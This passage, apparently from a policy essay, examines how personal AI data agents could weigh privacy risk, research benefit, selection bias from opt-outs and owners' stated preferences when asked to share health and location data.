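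The biggest difference is that research also benefits other people. Choi and colleagues point out that if the good effects on others outweigh the bad ones, individual choices produce too little sharing rather than too much. That could easily be true of a diabetes study, but it might not be true of a pool that sold risk scores to insurers. So the models give an agent no general reason to refuse research requests, but they show that a thousand agents could each answer correctly for their own owner and still produce a bad result for all the owners.

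A single agent can't fix that. Acemoglu and colleagues propose sharing through a mediator, and a data trust might play a similar role by negotiating how recipients may use the results. Pools could also avoid tying contributions to cheaper insurance or better care, since Choi and colleagues find that banning such price differences reduces the excess.

### Relatives and other people in the data

Some contributions expose specific people besides the owner. A doctor's record often mentions a parent's illness or a partner's drinking, and Safe Harbor requires removing identifiers of relatives, employers and household members as well as those of the patient. The owner's location data shows where their partner probably sleeps. If the partner has moved to escape a violent ex-husband, sharing that data could put the partner in danger.

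Genetic data can also reveal information about the owner's relatives, because parents and children share half their DNA, as do siblings on average. In 2018 police in California identified the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose DNA was on a public genealogy site. Those relatives had not agreed to help find him, and he had never uploaded his own DNA. El Emam and colleagues left genetic data out of their review because existing methods could not strongly protect it.

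Still, other details often identify a person more easily than DNA does. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes how Sweeney's team studied 579 Personal Genome Project volunteers who had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and named 241 of them by using those details and public records, without their DNA. According to *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, matching genomes to photographs has a low success rate on average.

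Neither request is for DNA, but a later one may be, and the agent's developers have to decide whether it should then consult the owner's relatives. One reason to consult them is that they bear some of the risk and otherwise get no say. But if each relative had a veto, one cousin could block a contribution that everyone else supported. Asking can also reveal too much. If an agent asks the owner's brother whether it may share data for a study of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited condition, he learns that he may develop it too.

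An agent should therefore not contact relatives on its own initiative. It should leave out details about other people when the study doesn't need them, and tell the owner if the remaining data could seriously affect an identifiable person. The owner can then decide whether to talk to that person. The agent should take particular care if the owner has an identical twin, because releasing one twin's genome in effect releases the other's. It should take the same care if someone at the owner's address is in hiding, and keep the location private until the owner responds.

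### An estimate for requests A and B

The chance that an outsider identifies the owner is the product of three probabilities: that the records leak, that someone then tries to identify people in them, and that the attempt identifies the owner.

| Input | Request A | Request B | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records escape | 5% (1% to 10%) | 5% (1% to 10%) | Guessed. The UK Biobank case shows that it happens, but not how often |
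| Someone tries to identify people | 30% (10% to 100%) | 30% (10% to 100%) | Guessed |
| The attempt finds the owner | 3% (0.013% to 25%) | 95% | Measured, but on other people's data |
| Result | 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200 | 1.4%, or about 1 in 70 | Calculated |

The 3% for request A is close to the result for Maine after Safe Harbor, so it applies to an attacker who already knows something about the owner's treatment. The 95% for request B comes from a study that Lermen and colleagues cite, in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. Ninety days of tracking records thousands of places and times, and an attacker who knows where the owner lives and works already has part of the information needed to single out the owner.

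The figure for request A could be badly wrong. Using all the lowest inputs gives a chance of about 1 in 8 million, and using all the highest gives 1 in 40. Most of that range comes from the measured input, because the studies looked at very different data and attackers. The comparison between the requests is more reliable because both use the same two guesses, which cancel out. Request B comes out about 30 times as risky as request A. The real gap is probably wider, since request A keeps the records in a controlled environment.

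For request B, the health agency can also identify the owner from the address where the phone is each night, even without a leak. The chance that the agency misuses this knowledge, or passes it to the police, is another guess. Request B also exposes the people the owner lives with and visits, while request A exposes hardly anyone else as long as it stays limited to readings and prescriptions.

The agent can improve one of these inputs by asking the pool to measure it. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes a way to do this. The pool's staff generate an artificial population that resembles the real one, draw a sample from it, and calculate how often an attacker would match a record in the sample to the right person. If the university did this with the fields in request A, the agent could use the result in place of the 3% and compare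 the risk with and without the antidepressant data before deciding what to offer.

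## Estimating the public benefit and whether the agent may count it

Whether the privacy risk of request A is worth taking depends partly on how much the owner's record would help the study. One more record adds almost nothing to a large study. But if enough people refuse, and they differ from the people who agree, the study can reach a wrong answer. An agent's developers have to consider both facts, because its default choice may apply to a million owners at once.

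### What one record adds

Suppose researchers want to know what share of people with type 1 diabetes take antidepressants. Their estimate will be slightly off because chance affects who ends up in the sample, and the standard error measures how far off it typically is. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the sample, so adding one person reduces it by a fraction of about 1/(2n).

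The standard error falls by 0.0005% if the owner joins 100,000 other people, but by 0.25%, or 500 times as much, if the owner joins a rare-disease registry of 200 people.

The relevant sample size can be much smaller than the whole pool. If the researchers behind request A want to compare people on one antidepressant with everyone else, and only 200 participants take it, the precision of the comparison depends mostly on those 200. An owner who takes that drug adds about as much as a new member of the rare-disease registry. If the agent removes antidepressants from the list before sharing it, it therefore removes much of the record's value to this study. The agent should ask the researchers which comparisons they plan and how many people they already have in the smallest group.

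### Why it matters who refuses

Now suppose that 10% of patients refuse. In this invented example, 8% of contributors take antidepressants, as do 16% of refusers, who may have more reason to worry about disclosure. The pooled data show a rate of 8%, but the true rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 16% = 8.8%.

The error from refusals is the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two groups, or 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 percentage points. It does not depend on the size of the pool, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it. With 100,000 contributors, the standard error is about 0.086 points, and the error from refusals is about nine times as large. With a million contributors, it is about 30 times as large because only the standard error shrinks, which makes the researchers more confident in the same wrong number. A random sample of about 1,250 patients would typically get as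 close to the truth as this pool of 100,000.

In a registry of 200, by contrast, the standard error is 1.9 points, more than twice the error from refusals. A pool therefore mostly needs more people while it is small, and the kinds of people it is missing once it is large.

Refusals unrelated to a study's subject do less damage than selective ones. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) imagine a study of a rare cancer in ten million adults that has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cases. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. Selective refusals can also create false links. In a simulation by the same researchers, anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated, but they could appear linked in the remaining data if both conditions affected who opted out.

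Partial refusals cause a similar problem. If the agent quietly drops the antidepressants from the prescription list, the researchers will count the owner as someone who takes none, which is worse for their study than having no record. The agent should label the list as incomplete. A label such as "mental health items withheld" would reveal what the owner wants to keep private, so "diabetes prescriptions only" is better.

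### Who is missing from research

UK Biobank shows how far volunteers can differ from the general population. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5.45% of the 9.2 million people invited joined. Participation was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Participants were also healthier, a pattern researchers call the healthy-volunteer effect. Among men aged 45 to 54, 4.5% of participants reported having diabetes, compared with 8.1% in a national survey. At ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46.2% lower for male participants and 55.5% lower for female participants than for men and women in the general population.

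Fry and colleagues argue that a pool need not be representative to show how a cause is related to a disease. If smoking damages volunteers' lungs, it probably damages other people's lungs too. This argument often holds, but van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, found clear exceptions when they compared participants with census records of the population that UK Biobank had invited. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were slightly less likely to.

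Van Alten's team then gave more weight to participants from groups that had rarely joined. This removed 87% of the bias on average in one set of comparisons. Most links between lifestyle and death changed little, which supports Fry and colleagues, but the link with exercise became much stronger. People who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of the most active people before weighting and 2.03 times after. Weighting also made the estimates less precise, because the half a million participants then gave only as much information as a representative sample 32% as large.

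Weights depend on facts recorded in both the pool and the census, such as age, education and housing. Census data do not include whether people trust researchers, so weighting may not correct for refusals that come from distrust.

Weighting also shows whose records a pool needs most. By the participation rates above, each UK Biobank volunteer from the most deprived areas represents about 32 invited people, and each one from the least deprived areas represents about 12. An agent could ask for a pool's participation rates by group and tell an owner that people like them are scarce in the pool. It should be careful with this argument, since an owner with little money may be less able to cope with a higher insurance premium or a lost job if the data leaks.

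The consent procedure changes who is missing from the data. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies that asked people for permission to reuse their health records. On average, 84% agreed under opt-in. One study used both procedures when asking Australian parents about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. In that study, 21% agreed under opt-in and 95.6% remained in the data under opt-out. People who opted in tended to have more education and higher incomes. Only two of the 15 studies used opt-out, so there is little evidence for comparing the procedures.

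The kinds of people who refuse also vary from study to study. The people who opted in across de Man's studies were more often men, whereas women were more likely than men to join UK Biobank. An agent therefore can't assume it knows which groups a pool lacks.

### England's opt-out

England has tried a health data scheme, care.data, that included everyone who did not object. A 2012 law required family doctors to upload patients' records to a central database for research and planning. A leaflet sent out in January 2014 had no opt-out form and no clear instructions for opting out, according to *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data*. In a survey of 1,400 people, only 23% remembered receiving the leaflet and 45% did not understand the scheme. Even among 600 family doctors, 80% felt they did not know enough about it. The scheme failed, and in 2018 the health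 service introduced a single national opt-out from the use of confidential records for research and planning.

The largest wave of refusals came in 2021, when the government revived its plan for family-doctor records before postponing it. Tazare and colleagues counted 1.34 million new opt-outs in June alone.

| Date | Share of patients with a national opt-out |
|---|---|
| May 2016, after care.data | 2.2% |
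| End of May 2021 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | 5.39% |
| January 2024 | 5.40% |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% |

The increase lasted. By the end of June 2021, people in their thirties had the highest opt-out rate (6.37%), and 5.53% of women had opted out compared with 4.41% of men. The rate was 2.31% in Doncaster and 11.35% in Oldham, and it had no clear relation to deprivation.

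Many of these people may have used the wrong opt-out. A separate one stops records from leaving the family doctor's practice for anything but care. According to medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026), use of this separate opt-out grew by only about a quarter after the 2021 announcement, because the health service directed people clearly only to the national opt-out.

Something similar seems to be happening in 2026 over the Federated Data Platform, which the US company Palantir supplies to the NHS. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, describes a letter to MPs in which the health innovation minister, James Frith, reported about 60,000 new opt-outs in four months and worried that mistrust of Palantir was making patients less willing to share data. (The letter also puts the opt-out rate before the 2021 wave at below 1%, but the NHS's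 own data put it at 2.77%.) But the national opt-out does not currently apply to that platform, as Ahmed (2026), in *NHS*, told Parliament in April. Someone who opts out because of Palantir therefore withdraws from medical research without affecting the platform. The legal objections that 44,000 people had filed by late September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*) did address the platform itself.

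An agent could prevent many of these mistakes by asking the owner what they object to, finding the opt-out that covers it, and checking whether the owner has already opted out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults in which 27% believed they had opted out, about five times the real rate. Another 36% did not know they could. In the same survey, people who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's data protection. The organisation concludes that opting out often reflects caution and a wish for control, not general opposition. That may be right, but most of those respondents had probably not opted out, so their answers are weak evidence about people who have.

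### Whether the refusals have done any damage

MedConfidential argues that opt-outs have had no material effect on research. England's cancer registry predicted that the national opt-out would destroy its dataset, and this did not happen. The group also argues that researchers would have publicised any serious damage they found in the pandemic data. Tazare and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can measure the damage, because the records needed to do so are the ones people withheld.

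Both arguments have some force, and the earlier formula helps estimate the likely size of the problem. At England's opt-out rate of 5.62%, if refusers took antidepressants twice as often as contributors, the pool would show a rate of 8% when the true rate was about 8.4%. That error would be a nuisance for many studies but would ruin few. If all of the 27% of people who believe they have opted out had really done so, the true rate would be 10.2% and the pool would still show 8%. UK Biobank has been very useful to researchers even though only about 5.5% of invited people joined, so a pool that about 5.6% of people have left still has value.

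The new European system has no refusal rates yet because its rules on research use do not apply until 2029, but Finland offers an early warning. According to *The European Health Data Space* (2026), which reports interviews with 27 experts in 23 European countries, media coverage in 2024 led to a surge of objections sent to Findata, the Finnish authority that grants access to health data, and the extra work delayed its services. People had to write those objections themselves, whereas a popular agent could send hundreds of thousands in an afternoon.

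Estonia told the other EU governments in January 2025 that a general right to opt out could erode the quality and completeness of research data, but it did not estimate the loss. Several experts feared that too much publicity would increase refusals, and one wanted an opt-out that was "accessible, not too complicated, not too much in your face either". Keeping an opt-out inconspicuous is a risky way to protect a data pool. Participation can collapse when a newspaper tells people about the opt-out, as happened in England, and personal data agents would notice it for their users.

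### When a million agents share a default

Suppose a million people with type 1 diabetes use the same agent, and for 100,000 of them it cannot tell whether they would agree to request A. Its developer has to decide what the agent does in those cases.

If the default is to refuse, the pool loses 100,000 people who never refused, and they may well differ from the rest. People who have been treated for depression often don't talk about it, so an agent may have less evidence of how they feel about sharing that fact. If the 100,000 are twice as likely as the others to take antidepressants, the study again shows 8% when the true figure is 8.8%. One agent switching to sharing would change the result by about 0.000008 points, while the developer could remove the whole error by changing the default.

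Sharing by default would not count as consent under EU law, and it would also expose many owners to the same privacy risk at once. With the rough inputs for request A, there is a 1.5% chance that the records leak and somebody tries to identify the people in them. That attempt would identify about 3% of the 100,000 owners, so around 3,000 people would lose their privacy together without having agreed to take part.

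When people make their own decisions, their mistakes vary and partly cancel out. A default shared by many agents repeats the same mistake in every uncertain case, so it works like a policy for the whole population, although no legislature has voted on it.

For contact tracing, adding up the value of individual records also gives the wrong total, because new participants meet one another too. If a tenth of the population takes part, extrapolating from what one more person adds suggests that raising participation to half would cover 9% of contacts, but it would actually cover 25%. A default can therefore do much more good or harm than the sum of the individual records' values suggests.

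Family-doctor practices in England already act as delegates, and their habits affect the national opt-out figures. Tazare and colleagues cite an analysis of 2017 data suggesting that a few practices were opting patients out by default. medConfidential disputes that this left many patients with an opt-out they didn't want, noting that the total kept rising after the health service wrote to everyone with a national opt-out in 2018 and invited them to reconsider. But the group also reports that fewer than ten practices account for 10% of the opt-outs that stop records from leaving a practice, or about 200,000 people. Some of these practices ask every new patient directly, and others may have recorded a refusal as a precaution because the national registration form doesn't include the question.

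A developer can reduce the number of uncertain cases by asking each owner a few general questions at the start. For the remaining cases, the developer should publish the default and the refusal rates that the default produces in different groups. It would be better still if the members of a cooperative or the trustees of a data trust chose the default, because a company that sells agents has no special authority to decide how much medical research a country can do.

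### The case for a duty to contribute

If refusals can damage research that everyone relies on, perhaps people ought to contribute. The philosopher John Harris gave two arguments for this view in 2005. The first is that we should prevent serious harm to others when we can, and research prevents serious harm. The second is that nearly everyone uses treatments that exist because earlier patients took part in studies, so someone who accepts the benefits and never contributes is unfairly free riding.

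G. Owen Schaefer, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer argued in 2009 that medical knowledge is a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it whether or not they helped to produce it, and that taking part in research is an important way to support it. They concluded that people should take part unless they have a good reason not to, whereas the usual attitude is that people need a good reason to join. An agent that applied this view would treat its owner's silence about contributing data as a yes rather than a no.

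These arguments were about medical research in general, including drug trials. Sharing records is usually less of a burden than taking part in a trial. In 2016 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian applied the duty of easy rescue, which is the duty to help others when doing so carries little or no risk, to research on records. They argued that this duty justifies dropping the consent requirement when the research carries minimal risk, partly because refusals distort the results.

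The comparison with saving a drowning child is weak when applied to a single record. The passer-by saves a life, but one record among 100,000 improves a study's precision by 0.0005%, and no one dies if its owner withholds it. The comparison better supports a rule that keeps everyone in the data, since such a rule can prevent real harm. Harris's fairness argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on how much one person's contribution matters. Someone who dodges a bus fare leaves the other passengers to pay, even though the bus company's accounts barely change.

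Angela Ballantyne and Schaefer also based a public rule on a personal duty, arguing in 2018 that the duty to take part in research justifies more research on identifiable health data without explicit consent. For some studies, ethics committees would consider the public good of the research, its transparency and its engagement with the public instead of whether obtaining consent was practical.

Barbara Prainsack's idea of data solidarity adds obligations for the people who use the data. In a 2022 proposal, she and her colleagues wanted to make it easier to use data where the public value is high and the risks are low, and to prohibit uses with unacceptable risks. People who are harmed would get support, and companies that profit would return some of the gains to the public. The use matters most, so an agent could be right to share glucose readings with a university study but refuse to share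 the same readings for an insurer's pricing model.

### Objections to the duty

Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple replied to Harris in 2007 that his arguments support only a general duty to help others and give something back, which people may fulfill in ways they choose. Someone who volunteers at a hospice has not failed morally by staying out of a diabetes study. If they are right, an agent cannot conclude from this duty that its owner owes anything to the researchers behind request A.

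Commercial gain weakens the argument from fairness. Stuart Rennie asked in 2011 whose interests a duty to take part would serve, given how much medical research is commercial. The worry is common outside philosophy too. In the Understanding Patient Data survey, about half of respondents supported NHS partnerships with universities, and 35% supported partnerships with technology companies. Some experts in *The European Health Data Space* feared that drug companies would gain the most from the new system. The European rules limit access fees to costs, so health systems cannot use them to share in the profits. The interview study suggests other returns, such as discounts on treatments developed with the data.

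The risk also differs between owners. An owner who has been treated for depression has more to lose from request A than one who has only ever needed insulin, and a duty of easy rescue applies only when helping is a small burden. Some harms can also affect a whole group even if no one identifies an individual's record. The same interview study describes how a pseudo-scientific group used anonymised UK Biobank data for racist ends. Someone from the population it targeted could reasonably feel less obliged to contribute to the next data pool.

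After the UK Biobank listings, an owner who doubts a pool's promises may be well informed, though distrust can sometimes be corrected with better information. A duty to contribute presupposes that the pool will use the data as agreed and keep it reasonably safe.

The fairness argument gives people a moral reason to contribute when the risk to them is low, the purpose is public and there is some reason to trust the pool. Request A comes fairly close to meeting these conditions if its secure environment passes the checks. Request B is far riskier, and the health agency has not explained what happens to the location data after 90 days. The reason to agree to Request B would be much stronger if the agency had settled that.

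### Whether a loyal agent may act on the duty

Even if the duty is real, an agent that shared data its owner would refuse to share might do good, but it would release the data wrongfully and breach its duty of loyalty. Three other ways of dealing with the public benefit are more defensible.

A loyal agent should count the public benefit of research, however large, only if the owner cares about it. If the owner gives to a diabetes charity every month, for example, the benefit to other patients is one of the owner's own aims, and the agent should count it.

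This fits the standard of informed preference, but the agent should not simply multiply the owner's generosity by the effect of one record. The result is close to zero even for a very generous person, so the agent would refuse nearly every large study. Most people who give blood or vote know that their own contribution is small and want to do their share anyway. The agent should find out whether its owner thinks about research the same way.

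This approach invites wishful thinking. A developer whose customers include research pools could easily build an agent that infers that every user is generous.

**The agent may advise the owner but never override them.** If an owner has no settled view, the agent can tell them that the study has few participants like them, explain the risk, and describe why some people think patients should contribute. The owner may then agree to something they would otherwise have ignored. If they refuse, the agent accepts this and does not keep raising the same argument.

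Advice takes up the owner's time and can turn into pressure. Because agents share defaults, a million of them could use the same persuasive sentence, which would amount to a recruitment campaign. Developers should publish the wording and should not accept payment from pools based on how many owners agree.

If a society decides that some data is too important to depend on individual choice, the law should impose the contribution. A legislature can require hospitals or laboratories to report the data, as many countries do for certain infectious diseases. The exceptions to the Article 71 opt-out work on the same principle. A law has advantages that a setting in an app lacks. It can apply to everyone, which avoids selective refusal in the records it covers. Legislators can publicly weigh one person's risk against other people's benefit, voters can remove them, and courts can check whether they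 exceeded their powers.

Porsdam Mann's and Ballantyne's arguments fit this approach best, since both call for changes to the rules on consent and neither permits a private delegate to deceive the person it represents. But a law alone does not create trust. Care.data failed despite being backed by an Act of Parliament, and the 2021 plan led more than a million people to opt out of other research as well.

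For request A, counting the owner's own concerns and giving advice work well together. The agent gives the public benefit as much weight as the owner does, explains it once if the owner has never considered it, and accepts the answer, because the owner is entitled to refuse even for a bad reason. For request B, the health agency may have legal powers to demand some of the data. If so, the agent should check that the demand stays within those powers, supply what the law requires, and tell the owner exactly what it handed over. Anything more the agency wants is a request for a donation, which the owner can refuse.

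## Establishing what the owner wants

To give research as much weight as its owner does, an agent has to know how much the owner values it. At least five things could count as what the owner wants, and they can all differ from one another.

Suppose the owner told the agent in January that they are happy to help diabetes research but that their mental health is private. Since then they have ignored three emailed invitations to join studies. Other people's choices are a further clue. In the Australian genetic screening project that Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, 78% of the participants who stated detailed preferences let universities use their data. Request A then has five possible answers:

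| Candidate for the real preference | What the agent knows | Answer to request A |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner says | Diabetes research is fine, mental health is private | Share the readings and the diabetes drugs only |
| What the owner has done | Ignored three invitations | Refuse |
| What similar people choose | Most let universities use their data | Share everything |
| What the owner would choose if informed | The study is about antidepressants and has few participants who take them | Share everything, if someone checks the files that leave the environment |
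| How the owner wants such choices made | They want to be asked about anything to do with mental health | Ask first |

An answer is right if it matches the owner's informed preference, but nobody can look that preference up. The owner's words, their past behaviour and other people's choices are only evidence of it. The owner's wishes about how the decision is made matter separately. Even if you are certain that a friend would lend you their car, they may be annoyed if you take it without asking.

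### When words and behaviour disagree

People often say they value privacy and then give it away for very little. Researchers have called this the privacy paradox since 2007. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reviews the evidence, including a German experiment with two online DVD shops. One shop charged a euro less but required the customer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Almost everyone bought from the cheaper shop, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

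Some commentators think behaviour shows what people really want, and conclude that they don't care much about privacy. Others think what people say is the better guide, because biases and manipulative design distort behaviour. Solove rejects both views because he thinks what people say and what they do don't contradict each other. People answering a survey say how much they value privacy in general, whereas the DVD buyer decided about one small risk in one shop. Somebody can care about privacy and still judge that a DVD seller is unlikely to do much with information about their income.

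If he is right, an agent should not work out a general "privacy score" from its owner's shopping and apply it to medical records. The three ignored invitations are also weak evidence, since the owner may have been busy or taken them for spam. Past behaviour is better evidence when the earlier decision closely resembles the new one. An owner who read the terms of two university diabetes studies and joined both has shown the agent quite a lot about whether they would want to join a third.

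A signed privacy form doesn't always reflect a real choice. The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026) describes US forms that said patients could opt out of sharing but did not let them. In a later article, *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026), the same patient, Rosenblat, describes trying to opt out, which involved a notary and hospital employees who gave wrong information. An agent that found such a signed form in its owner's file could infer that the owner had wanted to see a doctor, but not that they had wanted to share their data.

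Solove argues for regulating how organisations use data, because managing one's privacy is an endless task and even a perfectly rational person would do it badly. An agent can do much of the work, such as reading policies and filing opt-outs. But it cannot foresee how thousands of organisations will combine the data over the coming decades, so his argument still holds.

### How the question changes the answer

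The amount people will accept to give up their privacy differs from the amount they will pay to get it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each woman received a gift card for completing a survey. A $10 card kept the shopper's purchases anonymous, and a $12 card linked them to her name.

Some women received the anonymous $10 card first and could swap it for the $12 card. Of these, 52.1% kept it, turning down $2 for their data. Others received the $12 card first, and only 9.7% gave up $2 to protect the same data by swapping. When women chose between the two cards without receiving one first, 42.2% took the anonymous card if the researchers described it first and 26.7% if they described it second, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

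The final options were identical in every group, so if people placed a fixed value on privacy, the share would have been about the same in each. Only $2 was at stake, and the gap may be smaller or larger for medical records. Still, an owner whose data store starts out locked will probably seem to value privacy more than one who has already connected ten years of records to a chatbot, even if the two are equally cautious.

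Defaults can have a similar effect. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be notified, 48.2% agreed, compared with 96.3% when they had to tick a box to avoid it.

A second experiment with 235 people separated the effect of the default from that of the wording. With the positive wording ("Notify me"), 89.2% agreed if "yes" was already selected and 59.9% if "no" was. With neither selected, 88.5% agreed. The negative wording ("Do NOT notify me") lowered agreement by 12 to 18 percentage points.

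Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 people and got a different result. The default made no overall difference (60.5% agreed when the default was to be notified and 61.1% when it was not to be), but the wording made a large difference, with 91.7% agreeing under the positive wording and 28.9% under the negative. When they asked half of these people about receiving information on organ donation, the effect of the wording reversed, with 24.9% agreeing under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative.

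People may have misread the question, which would explain both results without their preferences being unstable. If about three-quarters of people overlooked the word "NOT" and clicked "yes" if they wanted the messages and "no" if they didn't, agreement under the negative wording would be about 29% for the health surveys and 62% for organ donation, close to what the researchers found. Defaults did matter in another part of the same study, where people imagined registering as organ donors. There, 73.5% agreed if they were already enrolled and 62.5% if they were not.

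An agent should therefore word its questions positively, with no answer selected in advance. It could repeat an important question a week later with the options in a different order. If the answer changes, the owner may not have a settled preference yet, and the agent should not turn either answer into a rule.

### What people say about sharing health data

Survey results are much more consistent on whom people trust than on how many are willing to share. *Sharing health data for research purposes* (Dotter, Haug and colleagues, 2025) reports a German telephone survey of 1,308 people from June 2022. The survey asked which organisations people would give their health data to if nobody could infer anything about them from it. Another German survey, *Health data sharing in Germany*, asked about sharing personal health data for medical research. The British figures from Understanding Patient Data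 measure support for the NHS working with each kind of organisation.

| Recipient | Haas and colleagues (actual choices) | Dotter and colleagues | *Health data sharing in Germany* | Understanding Patient Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities or public research bodies | 78% | 91% (German), 50.5% (worldwide) | 43% | About 50% |
| Government | 59% | 86% | Not given | Not given |
| Private sector | 34% | 30% (drug companies) | 29% (research institutions) | 42% (drug companies), 35% (technology companies) |

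The promise that nobody could infer anything probably explains part of the gap between the two German surveys. Few pools can fully keep that promise, so an agent should not use the 91% as evidence about request A.

Willingness to share also depends on the purpose. In Australia, 82.2% allowed health and medical research, but only 68.2% allowed research on populations and ancestry. In Britain, 45% supported using patient data for research and 35% supported using it to develop AI and digital tools. An owner who agrees to "research" may not be agreeing to the training of a commercial model.

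Stated willingness is also a poor guide to enrolment. *The Public's Awareness of and Attitude Toward Research Biobanks* cites a review of six countries in which 40% to 96% of people said they would contribute to a biobank, while participation ranged from 10% to 98%. *Public's attitudes on participation in a biobank for research* notes that people may agree more often in practice than in surveys, particularly when someone asks them in a hospital or clinic.

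Opt-out rates are just as hard to interpret. Germany automatically creates an electronic patient record for everyone with statutory health insurance who does not object. In November 2025, vzbv's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026) surveyed 1,000 insured people who had heard of the record, and 9% said they had objected to it or deleted it. But only 25% knew that researchers might use the records, so most of those who stayed in had not made a decision about research. The low opt-out rate therefore does not confirm that 91% would share data with German universities. According to heise online's *Electronic patient record*, the records were due to start going to a national research centre at the end of 2026 unless people opted out.

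Officials sometimes treat a willing majority as a reason to stop asking individuals. *Questioning the rhetoric of a ‘willing population’ in Finnish biobanking* quotes a ministry report that cited most Finns' willingness to support looser rules on secondary use of data. That reasoning is worse for a personal agent than for a ministry. If 91% of a million owners would agree to share their data and their agents shared everyone's, the agents would wrongly release the data of about 90,000 people.

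Dividing people into finer groups might reduce the errors, but dividing them by ethnicity would leave research with even less data about Black people. *Biobanking knowledge and donation willingness among musculoskeletal patients in England* found that the odds of reporting greater willingness to donate were 77% lower for Black patients than for white patients. Agents should not use ethnicity to predict preferences, because they would then refuse more often for Black owners, including the many who would have said yes.

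### Where people draw the line, and what an AI changes

The owner of glucose data might agree to share monthly averages but not a reading every five minutes, so "Would you share your glucose data?" is too crude a question. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary*, developed a more precise way of asking. They took 61 situations in which someone passes on private information, such as telling a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived domestic violence. For each situation, an AI model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In this example, the versions ranged from mentioning only that a friend had a healthier routine to giving the woman's name, the park where she jogs and the support centre she attends.

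Each of 169 American adults judged all nine versions of about ten messages, answering yes or no to each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to imagine being the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. They also told some participants that the sender's AI assistant would send the message automatically.

In 72% of cases, people accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single yes-or-no question would have missed which ones they accepted. Delegating to an AI assistant did not significantly reduce acceptance overall. However, identifying details made participants less likely to accept when the assistant did the sharing, while making no clear difference when they imagined sharing their own information by hand.

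People also agreed with each other less when an AI was involved. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, agreement among senders fell from 0.43 to 0.31, and among recipients from 0.51 to 0.35. The choices of similar people may therefore be a worse guide for an agent than for a human helper.

People's scores on a questionnaire about their general need for privacy did not predict how many messages they would accept, which fits Solove's argument. The scores did predict how strongly people reacted to identifying details, so general attitudes are still of some use.

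The messages were imaginary and mostly went to acquaintances, so a study of medical records might find something different. But the method is easy to adapt. An agent could show its owner nine samples of their own data, from monthly averages with an age band to five-minute readings with a birth date and postcode. It should ask "May I send this without checking with you?" rather than "Would you share this?", because the answers may differ.

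### How often to ask

Asking about every study gives the owner the most control and the most work. If an agent received two requests a week and the owner spent ten minutes considering each, that would take about 17 hours a year. Even so, 39.0% of respondents to a Swiss survey of about 5,000 people wanted a biobank to ask them about each new project, according to *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*. Another 29.4% said it would depend on the project, and 17.7% wanted to be asked just once.

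Broad consent is a single agreement to a wide range of future studies. It takes the least effort, but it can leave objections unrecorded. In the Australian project, 76.5% of 18,212 participants gave broad consent and did not answer the optional questions about who could use their data. Among those who did answer, only 33.7% allowed commercial use. If the rest felt the same way and their broad consent extends to companies, then companies could use the data of more than 9,000 people who would not have allowed it.

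Dynamic consent lets people set detailed preferences online and change them at any time. The Australian project offered this, and uptake depended heavily on how people reached the preferences page. Of those who enrolled through the portal without help and had to open the page from a menu, 22.6% used it. Uptake was 87.2% when the page was a step in enrolling and 100% when a staff member sat with the person, though these two groups had only 86 and 132 people. Of the portal users who made no choices, 91.3% had never opened the page, so the low uptake is poor evidence that they didn't care.

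Couples in which at least one partner had contacted the project with questions about data were also more cautious. Only 26.3% of their answers were yes, compared with 65.8% for everyone. Worried people may have been more likely to get in touch, or the project's replies may have made people worried.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta consent in the mid-2010s. Under meta consent, people first choose how researchers should ask them, and the choice can vary with the type of data and research. Someone might give broad consent for university studies, want a separate request for each commercial study, and refuse all use of their genome. Ploug and Holm later tried it in Denmark with a smartphone app. Meta consent would suit the Swiss respondents whose answer depended on the project.

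The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2019 that people's wish to choose a form of consent does not oblige researchers to provide every form. The objection is reasonable if each biobank has to build and run the system. A personal agent weakens it, because the owner's own software can keep the preferences and apply them to every pool. Meta consent still requires people to decide about categories before seeing any actual studies, so the agent should show a few examples.

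### A short script

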